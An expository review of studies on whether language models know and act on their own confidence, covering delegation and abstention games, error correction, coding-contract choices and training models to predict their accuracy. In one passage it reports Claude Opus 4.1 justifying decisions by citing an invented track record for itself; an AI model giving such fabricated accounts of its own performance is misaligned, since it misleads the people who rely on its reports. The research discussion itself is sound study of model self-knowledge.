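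## Whether confidence guides choices when no number is asked for

A model might be bad at putting its uncertainty into words and still act on it. Psychologists who study animals must judge confidence from actions, because a monkey can't say how sure it is. They give the animal a perceptual or memory test of varying difficulty and let it opt out of individual trials. An animal that mostly opts out when it would have failed seems to know something about its own chances of success. Psychologists also test whether an animal prepares for what it will need later, for example by choosing a tool or storing food.

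In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman borrows these methods because language models can produce convincing self-reports just by imitating their training text. A choice that succeeds only if the model knows its own state is harder to imitate, because no text shows which questions this particular model should leave to someone else. But an animal can learn to avoid stimuli that usually lead to mistakes without sensing any doubt, and a model could likewise avoid questions that look hard.

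### Answering or handing over

Ackerman's Delegate Game starts with a baseline test in which each model answers 447 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. Both sets come in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The test records the answers and, for some models, the probabilities assigned to them.

In the game, the prompt opens with an invented record of 50 earlier questions answered by the model and a teammate, which lets the experimenter set the teammate's accuracy. The record marks each of the teammate's answers right or wrong, but usually leaves the model's own answers unmarked. The model then sees a new question and, without having to state its confidence, either answers it or hands it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so if the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model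 should answer when its own chance of being right is above 60% and hand over the rest.

Ackerman measured how well a model's baseline result on a question predicted its decision to answer that question in the game. Difficulty could produce such a link by itself, because a model may both fail and avoid the questions that look hard. He therefore used partial correlations, which measure the link between x and y after removing what each shares with a third quantity z:

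r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If baseline results and decisions correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.50 with how easy the question looks, then their partial correlation, controlling for how easy it looks, is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20.

Ackerman controlled for subject and human-rated difficulty on the science questions, and for topic and answer type on the factual questions. Both sets also had controls for length and the share of characters that aren't letters. Where a model's probabilities were available, Ackerman added a control for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

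For many of the models, baseline results helped predict decisions, but the link was weak. Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, though the newest in the study dates from August 2025.

The entropy of a model's baseline answers was a better predictor, with partial correlations of nearly 0.5 for the best model on the multiple-choice questions. That makes sense if models act on uncertainty rather than correctness. Still, a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the remaining variation in decisions unexplained. The baseline is also an imperfect record of the model's state during the game, because when models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline one nearly 30% of the time.

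Together, the difficulty cues often predicted decisions at least as well as entropy or baseline results did. This comparison somewhat favours the cues, because a large group of predictors will fit some noise. With 15 cues and 500 questions, even cues unrelated to the decisions would produce a multiple correlation of about 0.17 unless the analysis corrects for this. But models clearly did use cues, and often badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted handing over a question were associated with better performance. For example, several models handed over more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

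These mistakes lowered the team's score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised it above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models rarely handed a question to their teammate, even one with a perfect record. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing an invented track record for itself. On one question it gave itself 22% against the teammate's 38% and handed the question over, and on another it gave itself 64% against 36% and answered.

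Ackerman also asked the models how likely they were to get each question right. Their ratings depended more on the difficulty cues than their decisions in the game did, and in most cases less on entropy. This is some of the most direct evidence that asking for a confidence rating encourages a model to judge by how hard the question looks. A simpler game without a teammate, in which a model could pass or risk losing a point, gave results between those of the ratings and the first game. Decisions to pass followed the model's guess about college-educated people more closely than decisions to delegate did.

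A link with entropy could also arise without any self-monitoring, because in the multiple-choice game the option to hand over shares the total probability with the answers. Suppose handing over always gets 30% and the four answers share the other 70%. If the model strongly favours one answer, that answer might get 63% and win. If it favours all four equally, each gets 17.5%, so the model hands the question over even though that option still has only 30%. To check for this, Ackerman had some of the models choose whether to answer or hand over before they could give an answer. The effect shrank, but in general it didn't disappear.

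### Avoiding an earlier answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model gets a question from the baseline test again but can't see its earlier answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that that answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out which answer it would normally give and avoid that answer.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the first response had been "lost in transmission". If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, the increase is 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

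A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Random choice doesn't fit the results, because models with raised scores did better than chance on questions they had originally got wrong. Most models usually switched to their baseline runner-up, so they weren't usually picking implausible options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

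How hard a question looks can't explain this, because difficulty doesn't reveal which of four options the model chose. The Second Chance Game therefore avoids the main objection to the Delegate Game. But it tests whether a model can use its likely answer, not whether it knows how good that answer is, and the two abilities don't seem to go together. When Grok 3 handed a question over, it often mentioned the answer it would have given, and on the short-answer factual questions this often matched its baseline answer. Yet it didn't change its answers more than usual in the Second Chance Game on the same question set.

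### Declining to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, from Kumaran's group at Google DeepMind, lets models decline to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each received 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and asked for a stated confidence in another prompt. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and told the models to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer.

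GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The researchers measured how well several quantities from outside this phase predicted its choices, using pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes:

| Predictor on its own | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Probability of the option chosen in the first phase | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Ten summaries of the question's meaning and wording | 0.017 |
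| Similarity to the best-matching Wikipedia text | 0.005 |

In a statistical model that included them all, answer probability had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. Difficulty mattered more for Gemma, remaining a clear predictor even with answer probability included.

The difficulty score for a question is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o got it right. For GPT-4o, this is its own success rate, not a measure of how hard the question is for others, so the result can't show that GPT-4o ignores general difficulty. It does show that GPT-4o's choices followed how strongly it favoured an option more than how often it would be right. These two measures differ in the same way as output consistency and accuracy.

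Abstaining didn't help GPT-4o much. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. By subtraction, it was probably right about 60% of the time when it had to answer the questions it otherwise declined.

Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability and difficulty. It correlated only moderately with answer probability (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was the worse guide to correctness. The confidence a model states in one prompt therefore shares something with its choice to abstain in another that the answer probabilities don't capture. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The link can't be a by-product of options competing for probability, because the confidence prompt had no option to abstain.

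### Moving the threshold and steering the choice

In another phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models had to rate their confidence silently and output only an option. For GPT-4o, the threshold T at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

where C is its answer probability from the first phase, as a percentage. At a probability of 80%, T is about 46%, although a model that followed the instruction exactly would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%. GPT-4o was thus too cautious, and it gave its own confidence nearly twice the weight of the threshold. The corresponding weight was 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma had largely ignored the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most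 abstention at a threshold of 100%. Models can apparently combine a confidence signal with a rule, but in Gemma's case only with the right wording.

For the causal test, the researchers steered Gemma on 500 questions. They built the steering direction from 25 trials on which Gemma clearly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly did, all with correct answers. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with strong low-confidence steering and 53.7% with strong high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the latter made it attempt questions it knew less about.

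The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The 67% is less informative than it seems, because Gemma always gave its most likely option and so abstained exactly when abstaining had the highest probability. A shift of probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same as a decision to answer, and we would expect it to account for most of the effect.

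The direction has a similar problem. The researchers chose the trials used to build it by the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so it could represent willingness to answer rather than confidence in the answer. Adding difficulty to the analysis barely changed the result, but that doesn't rule out this possibility. A better test would build the direction from first-phase trials, where abstaining wasn't possible, and check whether it changed abstention in the second phase.

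### Rejecting a finished answer

A model's choice to keep or change its answer is a better test of the second-order account, which includes a separate evaluation step. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, the same group had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed Gemma its answer in a new prompt and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. Finally, Gemma answered the trivia question again.

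Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The log probability of an answer predicted whether Gemma would accept it with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.832. Among wrong answers, log probability did no better than chance (0.481), while stated confidence still predicted which ones Gemma would reject (0.737). A probe at the newline after the answer, where Gemma stores its evaluation, predicted these rejections more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.89 or 0.96 depending on the analysis.

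The researchers conclude that this rules out a first-order account. But a confidence rating and a yes-or-no verdict answer nearly the same question, so the rating should predict the verdict regardless of how Gemma produces either one. Log probability also doesn't capture how Gemma's probability was spread over rival answers, a limitation shared by the group's earlier work on the newline.

Gemma's second answers are better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, even though it had already chosen the most likely token at every step in its first answers. If the second answers had depended only on Gemma's original probabilities, and those were reasonably well calibrated, replacing the most likely answers with the next most likely ones should have lowered accuracy. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had accepted, and about a third of these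 changes produced a correct answer. Something it computed after the first answer must have identified mistakes better than chance.

The researchers also claim that the newline probe can predict which errors Gemma can fix. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than guessing. The probe's AUROC rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 when the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers it hadn't written. In that version, however, Gemma only has to reject the planted answer and give its own, so the probe may be detecting whether Gemma knows the answer. The probe still improved the prediction after the researchers controlled for a separate estimate of what Gemma knows, but an AUROC of 0.614 is only modest evidence for the claim.

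In causal tests, scrambling the answer almost completely removed Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and restoring the original activations at the newline brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing the newline's information from an otherwise normal run had no effect, but removing it did weaken the ability when the information at the answer's last token was also gone. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the information.

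Gemma rejected unrelated planted answers almost perfectly and plausible ones less well. This supports the earlier point that Gemma's evaluation works on anyone's answer, which makes the evaluation hard to treat as private.

### Taking on work before trying it

An agent often has to decide whether to attempt a task before it has an answer to check. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

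The researchers then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, which it could accept or decline. The model earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. It had a 50% chance of solving any given task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it would solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

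Profit here depends on where the model sets its cut-off as well as on discrimination. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for every task it can do and 70% for every task it can't. Its AUROC is 1, but if it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts every contract and earns nothing. If it moves its cut-off to 80%, it earns the maximum.

The models that performed well were roughly those that began accepting fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do and still overestimated its chance of success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. After eight contracts, every model's average prediction of success was still above 50%, even though the prompt included a record of its failures.

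Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely tracked whether its stated chance of success was above a cut-off. They take this as a sign that the models report the confidence they act on. But each model had to give the percentage and then the decision in the same reply, so it could have made the decision fit the number it had just written, whatever that number was based on. The abstention study avoids this problem by collecting stated confidence in a separate prompt.

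In a longer test on real software repairs, models gave a new confidence estimate after each of up to 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but they also gained it slowly on repairs that failed.

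### Acting on difficulty

All these results could in principle come from a model that estimates how hard a question is for solvers in general and acts on that estimate. Some of the experiments rule this out better than others.

| Experiment | Guard against difficulty | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate Game | Statistical controls for several cues and human ratings | Difficulty that the controls miss |
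| Abstention, GPT-4o | GPT-4o's own success rate | Difficulty for other solvers |
| Abstention, Gemma | GPT-4o's success rate, and Gemma's own in the steering analysis | Difficulty that neither model's results capture |
| Error detection | Different answers to a question | Judging by how plausible the answer looks |
| Programming contracts | None | Acting on difficulty alone |

The contract results cannot distinguish self-knowledge from a sense of general difficulty because of how Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks. To give every model the same 50% chance of success, they used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, with small adjustments for two later models. A model that judged general difficulty perfectly but had no self-knowledge could therefore earn the maximum.

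Statistical controls are better, but they remove the effect of difficulty only if they measure it well. Suppose a question's true difficulty correlates at 0.6 with both a model's baseline results and its decisions, and nothing else connects results and decisions. Results and decisions will then correlate at 0.36. If the available controls correlate at 0.7 with true difficulty, the partial correlation is still about 0.22. The highest figure for baseline results in the Delegate Game was 0.3, so imperfect controls could account for much of it. They could less easily account for the figure of nearly 0.5 for entropy.

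A stronger test would use questions on which models disagree, as in the work on predicting errors. The Delegate Game already provides most of the data, since all the models worked from the same question sets. Researchers could check whether each model's entropy predicts its own decisions better than it predicts another model's. In the earlier example of the long sum and the organist, suppose the teammate is right 75% of the time. A model that has a 60% chance of getting the sum right and knows the organist's birth year should hand over the sum and answer the question about the organist, while a model that acts on general difficulty would do the reverse.

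## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

A model that states 95% confidence in everything may have good information about which of its answers are likely to be right but not use it when stating its confidence. Training can reward it for using that information. Researchers take thousands of questions, record how often the model gets each one right, and train the model to predict those results. They then test it on topics left out of the training.

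The model in the earlier example gets 90% of geography questions right and 40% of law questions. If researchers train it to predict its accuracy on both subjects, it could simply learn these two rates, which wouldn't help it predict its accuracy on eye diseases. If it learned to read its own uncertainty, its predictions should hold up on eye diseases too. Improvement only on questions similar to the training ones therefore suggests that the model has learned which topics it does badly on. If its predictions also improve on new topics, that suggests it has learned a more general signal. But that signal could be an estimate of how hard questions are for everyone, so transfer alone can't establish self-knowledge.

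### Ten models and five sets of questions

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families on five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, medical exam questions with four, and computer-generated arithmetic with four or ten. They held out whole topics for testing, excluding ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease from the medical training questions, and computer science, history and philosophy from the MMLU-Pro ones. The held-out arithmetic topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, was much closer to its training topics, which included addition of one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer ones.

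The models had to predict their accuracy before answering. The researchers attached a probe to the end of the network and trained the two together so that the probe's output matched the probability the original model had put on the correct option. The trained network could no longer answer questions, so it is a modified copy that predicts the original model's results. The prediction comes from the probe, not from generated text.

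Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison changes both the network's training and the way confidence is measured. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe far outperformed stated confidence without any change to the network. The study doesn't include the same probe trained on an unmodified network as a baseline, so the rise can't be attributed to what the network learned.

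### Accuracy close to the training questions, consistency further away

On the held-out medical topics, one model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its output consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). Output consistency is high whenever a model strongly favours one option, right or wrong. The predictions of this model, Qwen3.5-9B, were good when it reliably chose the right option. When it reliably chose a wrong one, they were often far too high and never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

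A predictor with access to how strongly the model favoured an option, but not to whether the option was right, would behave in just this way. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it puts nearly all its probability on one option, and 25% of the time when it spreads its probability evenly over four. The predictor's best estimates would be 80% in the first case and 25% in the second. Its estimate would never fall below 25%, and it would be about 80 points too high whenever the model put nearly all its probability on a wrong option.

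On the held-out multiplication problems, the order reversed, and the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The predictions were therefore low even for many problems on which the model consistently chose a wrong option.

Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all five sets. The table gives the predictions' correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, averaged over models. Positive figures mean the predictions followed accuracy more closely.

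| Trained on | Tested on | Probe at the end of the network | Probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Science or medicine | All five sets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

For the right-hand column, the researchers retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network instead of at the last layer. The last layer's activations feed directly into the option probabilities, so a probe there might pick up consistency only because it is close to the output. With the probe moved, predictions got worse overall (the correlation with accuracy was 0.55) and no longer tracked accuracy on arithmetic. They still followed consistency, so closeness to the output doesn't explain that result.

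Early in training on science and medicine, the models' predictions followed consistency on both the training questions and the held-out topics. With further training, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, which the models saw eight times each, but still followed consistency on the held-out topics. The late gain on the training questions looks a lot like memorising results. On arithmetic, predictions switched to following accuracy almost at once.

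To measure distance more finely, Yax and colleagues used a separate network to compare the meaning of each of 38,581 test questions with the 100 most similar questions in each training set. The less similar the training questions were, the more the predictions resembled consistency rather than accuracy. This correlation was 0.49, but only 0.07 with the probe in the middle of the network. Sums make up 24,000 of the test questions, and they resemble other sums far more than they resemble questions about skin disease, so much of the 0.49 correlation could reflect the difference between arithmetic and everything else.

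### What the arithmetic models learned

Yax and colleagues describe tracking accuracy as a third-person form of self-knowledge. The model has learned from its record how well it does on certain kinds of questions, which an observer could also learn from the same record.

That fits the geography-and-law example, but a model that knew only its success rate on each topic couldn't achieve a correlation of 0.99 on multiplication. Those test questions are all on one topic, so such a model would make the same prediction for each, and its predictions wouldn't correlate with anything. The model must be distinguishing between individual problems. Surface cues would help, since multiplying by 1 is easier than multiplying by 7. Such cues indicate which problems are hard, but the model also seems to identify the ones on which it firmly chooses a wrong option.

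The network may simply have got better at arithmetic. Its training target for each of 108,000 arithmetic problems was the probability on the correct option, so the targets carried information about the correct answers. A network that learned to calculate the product could compare it with the option the original model would choose. Its predictions would then show that a stronger model can assess a weaker one, not that the weaker model can assess itself. This would also explain why the effect vanished when the probe was in the middle of the network, where the multiplication may not yet be complete. The study doesn't test this explanation, but one could do so by checking whether the trained network's activations identify the correct option more often than the original's do.

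### Whether reading consistency is self-knowledge

The link between stated confidence and consistency is the more interesting result for the dispute about introspection. Yax and colleagues call it first-person because they think the model detects a property of its own state, namely how concentrated its beliefs about the options are. When models were trained only on sums, their stated confidence still tracked their consistency on philosophy questions, which rules out the explanation that they had learned a list of their weak topics in training.

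A model's ability to predict its own consistency could also come from a general estimate of difficulty. A question that most models find hard will usually make any one model's answers less consistent, so a network that estimated difficulty for models in general would also predict its own consistency fairly well, on any topic. Separating this explanation from introspection would require testing how well another model predicts the same consistency. Yax and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so introspection remains unproven.

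Most of the data needed to test whether a model's predictions reflect something particular to that model or just the difficulty of the questions already exists, because all ten models answered the same questions. Suppose Qwen's trained predictions correlate at 0.94 with Qwen's consistency. A correlation of only 0.60 with Llama's consistency would mean the predictions contain a good deal of information specific to Qwen, while one of 0.90 would mean they mostly reflect how hard the questions are. A stricter test would be to train Llama on Qwen's record and see whether it predicts Qwen's consistency as well as Qwen does. Qwen wouldn't necessarily do better, since Xiao and colleagues found that two large models trained in this way predicted each other's results about as well as their own. The analysis of distance can't settle the question, because it averages the predictions and the consistency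 over all ten models, which removes whatever is peculiar to one.

There is still some reason to favour the first-person reading. A correlation of 0.94 accounts for 88% of the variation in Qwen's consistency. An estimate that wasn't specific to Qwen would probably account for less, because models often differ in which factual questions they get right. The network could also plausibly estimate its own consistency, since the modified copy keeps most of the machinery that produced the original's answers. Training may only need to make it output how closely the options compete.

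Even if that is right, the result wouldn't meet Song and colleagues' standard for introspection, at least on multiple-choice questions. Anyone with access to the original model can run it once and calculate its exact consistency from the option probabilities, using no more computation than the trained copy does. The result could meet Comșa and Shanahan's lower standard if the probe's output counts as a self-report, which is debatable.

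Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency is the signal that generalises because a model has no better evidence of its own about whether it is right. They cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence about what they saw also matched the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy.

### Other definitions of a good report

Training can also aim at what a model says, and studies have used different targets. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) taught models to state a confidence based on how well several sampled answers to each question agreed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a similar match between confidence and agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to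 Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models when their reply about whether they knew the answer matched the result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli) taught Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct.

These aims come apart when a model gives the same wrong answer every time:

| Study | What the training rewarded | Desired report on a firmly held mistake |
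|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Predicting the probability on the correct option | Near 0% |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Stating how often answers with this much agreement are right | High confidence |
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly, stating a confidence close to the agreement among samples | High confidence |
| Park and colleagues | Answering correctly, and saying "yes" or "no" to match the result | "No" |
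| Cacioli | Stating a figure based on the number of correct samples | 5% |

Two of these studies trained models on targets that a model could learn from the consistency of its own answers alone. The other three used targets that depend on information consistency doesn't provide, so a model can't fully learn them without another source for that information.

### From ratings to comparisons

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether models use a single uncertainty signal for different tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, school maths problems and trivia. In one task, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the other, it saw two questions, chose which one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both. If both tasks draw on the same signal, training on one should improve performance on the other.

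The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence on three sets it had not trained on: popular misconceptions, medicine and law.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The benefit of training on ratings carried over to new subjects, although the gain in law was not statistically significant. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so better answers don't explain the improvement. Calibration improved in medicine and law but not on TruthfulQA, where calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Agreement between samples is a poor guide to truth on questions that invite a common mistake.

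Training on comparisons didn't improve the model's ratings, and training on ratings didn't help it pick the question on which its samples agreed more. The one case of transfer between the tasks was on medical questions, where the model trained on ratings got better at picking the question it went on to answer correctly (0.66 before, 0.74 after). Results for Llama were broadly similar, except that training on both tasks didn't improve its comparisons.

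Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned ratings and comparisons as separate routines rather than as two uses of one uncertainty signal. That conclusion may be too strong. Fine-tuning teaches a model to produce a particular kind of output, so a model with a single signal might still have to learn separately how to use it for each kind. The tasks also differ in timing, because the model makes its comparison before answering either question.

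A difficulty heuristic could explain the transfer to new subjects, since a model's sampled answers tend to agree less on hard questions. The lack of transfer between tasks is harder to explain, whether the model relies on an estimate of difficulty or of its own uncertainty. With either estimate readily available, it should be able to compare two questions as easily as it rates one.

### Rewarding faithful confidence

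Liu and colleagues distinguish factual calibration, where stated confidence matches accuracy, from faithful calibration, where it matches the model's own uncertainty. A false answer stated with high confidence is still faithful if the model's uncertainty about it is low. They measure that uncertainty by sampling other responses and checking how consistent those responses are with each sentence of the original.

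Their method builds on a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The main part of the score is the match between the confidence stated for each sentence and the agreement among samples, and there are further rewards for correct answers, factual calibration and format. The new element is a second-level judgement. The model predicts what share of its confidence figures are faithful, and a response with above-average faithfulness has that part of its advantage multiplied by

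1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If three of a response's four figures are faithful, the actual share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 gives a multiplier of 2, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75.

Because the gap is squared, small prediction errors barely lower the multiplier. If the actual share always lay between 0.6 and 1, a model that predicted 0.8 every time would never get a multiplier below 1.96. It could earn nearly the whole bonus by learning how faithful it is on average, without judging individual responses.

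Liu and colleagues trained their models on one dataset and report that the improvement generalised across ten tasks in at least six subject areas. Their best result was a 63% advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the improvement transferred so broadly, the models probably didn't just learn a list of their weak topics. As with Steyvers and colleagues' models, they may still have learned a general sense of difficulty, because the training target is agreement among samples, which usually falls as questions get harder.

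### Asking a model whether it knows

Park and colleagues tried hardest to exclude heuristics. In one prompt the model answers a trivia question, and in a separate one it replies yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" It gets one point for a correct answer and one for a yes or no that matches whether its answer was correct. The researchers reward correctness because, when they rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and "no" every time it was asked whether it knew the answer.

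Because the score depends on two separate prompts, the researchers used an evolution strategy instead of ordinary training. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy, and shifted the original model's weights towards the changes that scored best.

Their main measure, d′, compares how often the model says yes when its answer is right (the hit rate) with how often it says yes when its answer is wrong (the false alarm rate):

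d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The score is Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate), where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. A hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40% give a score of 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09. A model that says yes equally often whether it is right or wrong scores 0. Five small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families scored between 0.04 and 0.64 before training and between 0.89 and 1.02 after it. Without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95.

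d′ corrects for a general tendency to say yes, but not for judging by difficulty. The geography-and-law model from earlier answers 90 of 100 geography questions and 40 of 100 law questions correctly. If it says yes to every geography question and no to every law question, its hit rate is 90 out of 130 and its false alarm rate is 10 out of 70. Its d′ is then 1.57, higher than that of any model in the study, even though it used only the topic.

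Evidence against heuristics therefore has to come from transfer. Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained only on English trivia, also improved on three other sets of factual questions, with d′ rising from 0.30 to 1.12 on one of them. It improved in Chinese, Korean and Spanish too, though it answered fewer than 10% of those questions correctly. When a prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen's choice to answer or decline matched its ability 78% of the time, up from 60%. These results are hard to explain by a trick specific to one dataset or prompt, but a broad estimate of difficulty would still work after all these changes.

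A test with invented facts gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half the question-and-answer pairs in FictionalQA, a set about events that never happened, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%. They then trained it to judge its knowledge of real trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, though that training included no questions about whether it knew the fictional facts. If the test covered both halves of the set, as an accuracy of about 50% suggests, a general sense of difficulty is a poor explanation for the rise, because nothing in an invented fact indicates whether this model was taught it.

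The model might still be recognising questions it had seen before, without checking whether it could recall the answers. That would be familiarity, as in Reder and Ritter's arithmetic experiment, but it would come from the model's own training. A good follow-up would train two copies of the model on opposite halves of the question set, then have each predict which questions in the full set it could answer. If each copy picked mainly questions from its own half, the difference could only come from what each had learned.

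Training also raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen from 36% to 51%, which complicates comparing its d′ before and after, because the two scores describe different sets of answers. Park and colleagues also applied an existing method that trains for calibration alone. In the same model, it cut the calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised the AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for their own method. Calibration training evidently taught the model mostly to state lower confidence.

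### A preregistered failure and its repair

Cacioli published his plan for *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* before running the experiment, including the results that would make him stop. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. As planned, he trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods.

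The attempt failed. The AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. The filter caused the failure by removing the questions Gemma usually got wrong. Gemma had answered 963 of the 2,000 questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times, so almost all the remaining targets were near 95%, and a model can meet such targets by always saying 95%.

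In an unplanned, exploratory fix, Cacioli put the missing questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now rated almost every answer either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and 22% of those it rated 5%. As a control, he trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501.

The study's training targets count the correct answers among ten samples, so ten identical wrong answers get 5%, even though they are perfectly consistent in Yax and colleagues' sense. The study nevertheless describes the training as compressing ten samples' worth of self-consistency into one rating. Its "self-consistency" signal has an AUROC of 0.999 largely because the targets are computed using the answer key. The study also reports that the rating keeps about 77% of this signal, but guessing already scores 0.5, so the rating keeps only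 about 55% of the signal's margin over chance (0.274 out of 0.499).

A difficulty heuristic could explain the repaired result. Gemma always got 85% of the training questions either right or wrong, so it may have learned the features typical of each group, as Cacioli acknowledges. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffling breaks the link between the targets and every feature of the questions, including their difficulty. Transfer to MMLU was small, with the AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.616, and is hard to interpret because accuracy there jumped from 54% to 77% as the model changed the format of its answers.

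## Whether reasoning before rating changes where the confidence comes from

Most of the models discussed so far rated their confidence without first writing out their reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to write out their reasoning, often at length, before they reply. When such a model states its confidence, it can draw on this text, called a reasoning trace, including any alternatives it raised and steps that failed.

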